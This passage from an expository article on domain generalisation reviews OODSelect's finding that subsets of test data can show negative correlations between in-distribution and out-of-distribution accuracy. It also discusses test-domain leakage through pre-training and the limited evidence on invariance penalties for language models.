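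Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts within datasets that appear to have none. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pre-training and hyperparameters, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. They measured the correlation between the two accuracies on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

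| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. Both can hold because a large gain on a few images can outweigh a small loss on many. For example, a model that is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the rest is about 3 points more accurate overall. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

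The algorithm searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is unsurprising in itself. But the correlation was also negative for models not used in the search, though it was weaker when those models came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong, so the selected subsets are not just collections of difficult images.

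These checks do not establish that shortcuts are the cause. Suppose two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently. A model that learns the first hospital's practice more accurately will make more errors on those images at the second, even if it uses no shortcut. The researchers could compare the X-ray subset with patient records, but most of the other datasets lack such information. In the preprint, they write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the published version they write only that it "can be" one.

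The experiment also does not show whether invariance methods would help on these subsets, because it compares models with one another rather than invariance penalties with ERM. PACS, which many studies of invariance methods use, has by far the smallest such subset. A small gain or loss there is weak evidence about how well a method removes shortcuts.

### What large-scale pre-training changes

Pre-training makes an "unseen" domain harder to define. DomainBed keeps images from the test domain out of training, but the network may have learned from similar images during pre-training. Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual definition of the task does not cover pre-trained weights. Training from scratch would avoid the problem, but PACS and VLCS are too small for that. To reduce leakage from the test domain, Yu and colleagues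 recommend weights from self-supervised pre-training, which uses no labels. They also recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one.

The PACS results in the 2026 comparison are consistent with such a leak. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and every method with per-style scores, including IRM, reached between 95% and 99% on unseen photographs. On unseen sketches, accuracy ranged from 71% to 84%. Photographs may also be easier to classify, but when every method scores at least 95% on them, they are of little use for comparing methods.

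Models trained on images and text from the web raise the same problem on a larger scale. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on their selected subsets without further training. For these models, higher accuracy on the ordinary data went with higher accuracy on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17.

A high score from a web-trained model is weak evidence that its training method handles distribution shift. The researchers warn against concluding that these models avoid the shortcuts that misled the others. The web-trained models did not train specifically on the benchmark's training domains, so they had little reason to learn shortcuts from them. They may also have seen the public test images during pre-training, in which case the benchmark did not test them on new data.

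Comparisons are more informative when all methods start from the same pre-trained weights, because any test-domain information leaked through pre-training then affects all of them. The leak can still shrink the differences between methods. If pre-training has already supplied the features for the test domain, an invariance penalty can add little to ERM.

### Tests on language models

There is much less evidence on language models than on image classifiers, and it mostly concerns small models. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, an invariance term raised accuracy by about 2 points, slightly less than a contrastive term did on its own. IRMv1's gain on CivilComments was far larger.

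Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also used CivilComments for their only test on text. Among 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on almost half of the test comments. Average accuracy could therefore rise while accuracy on many comments fell. All these experiments use classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so they give little indication of whether an invariance penalty would help a reward model, which learns to score a language model's free-form answers.
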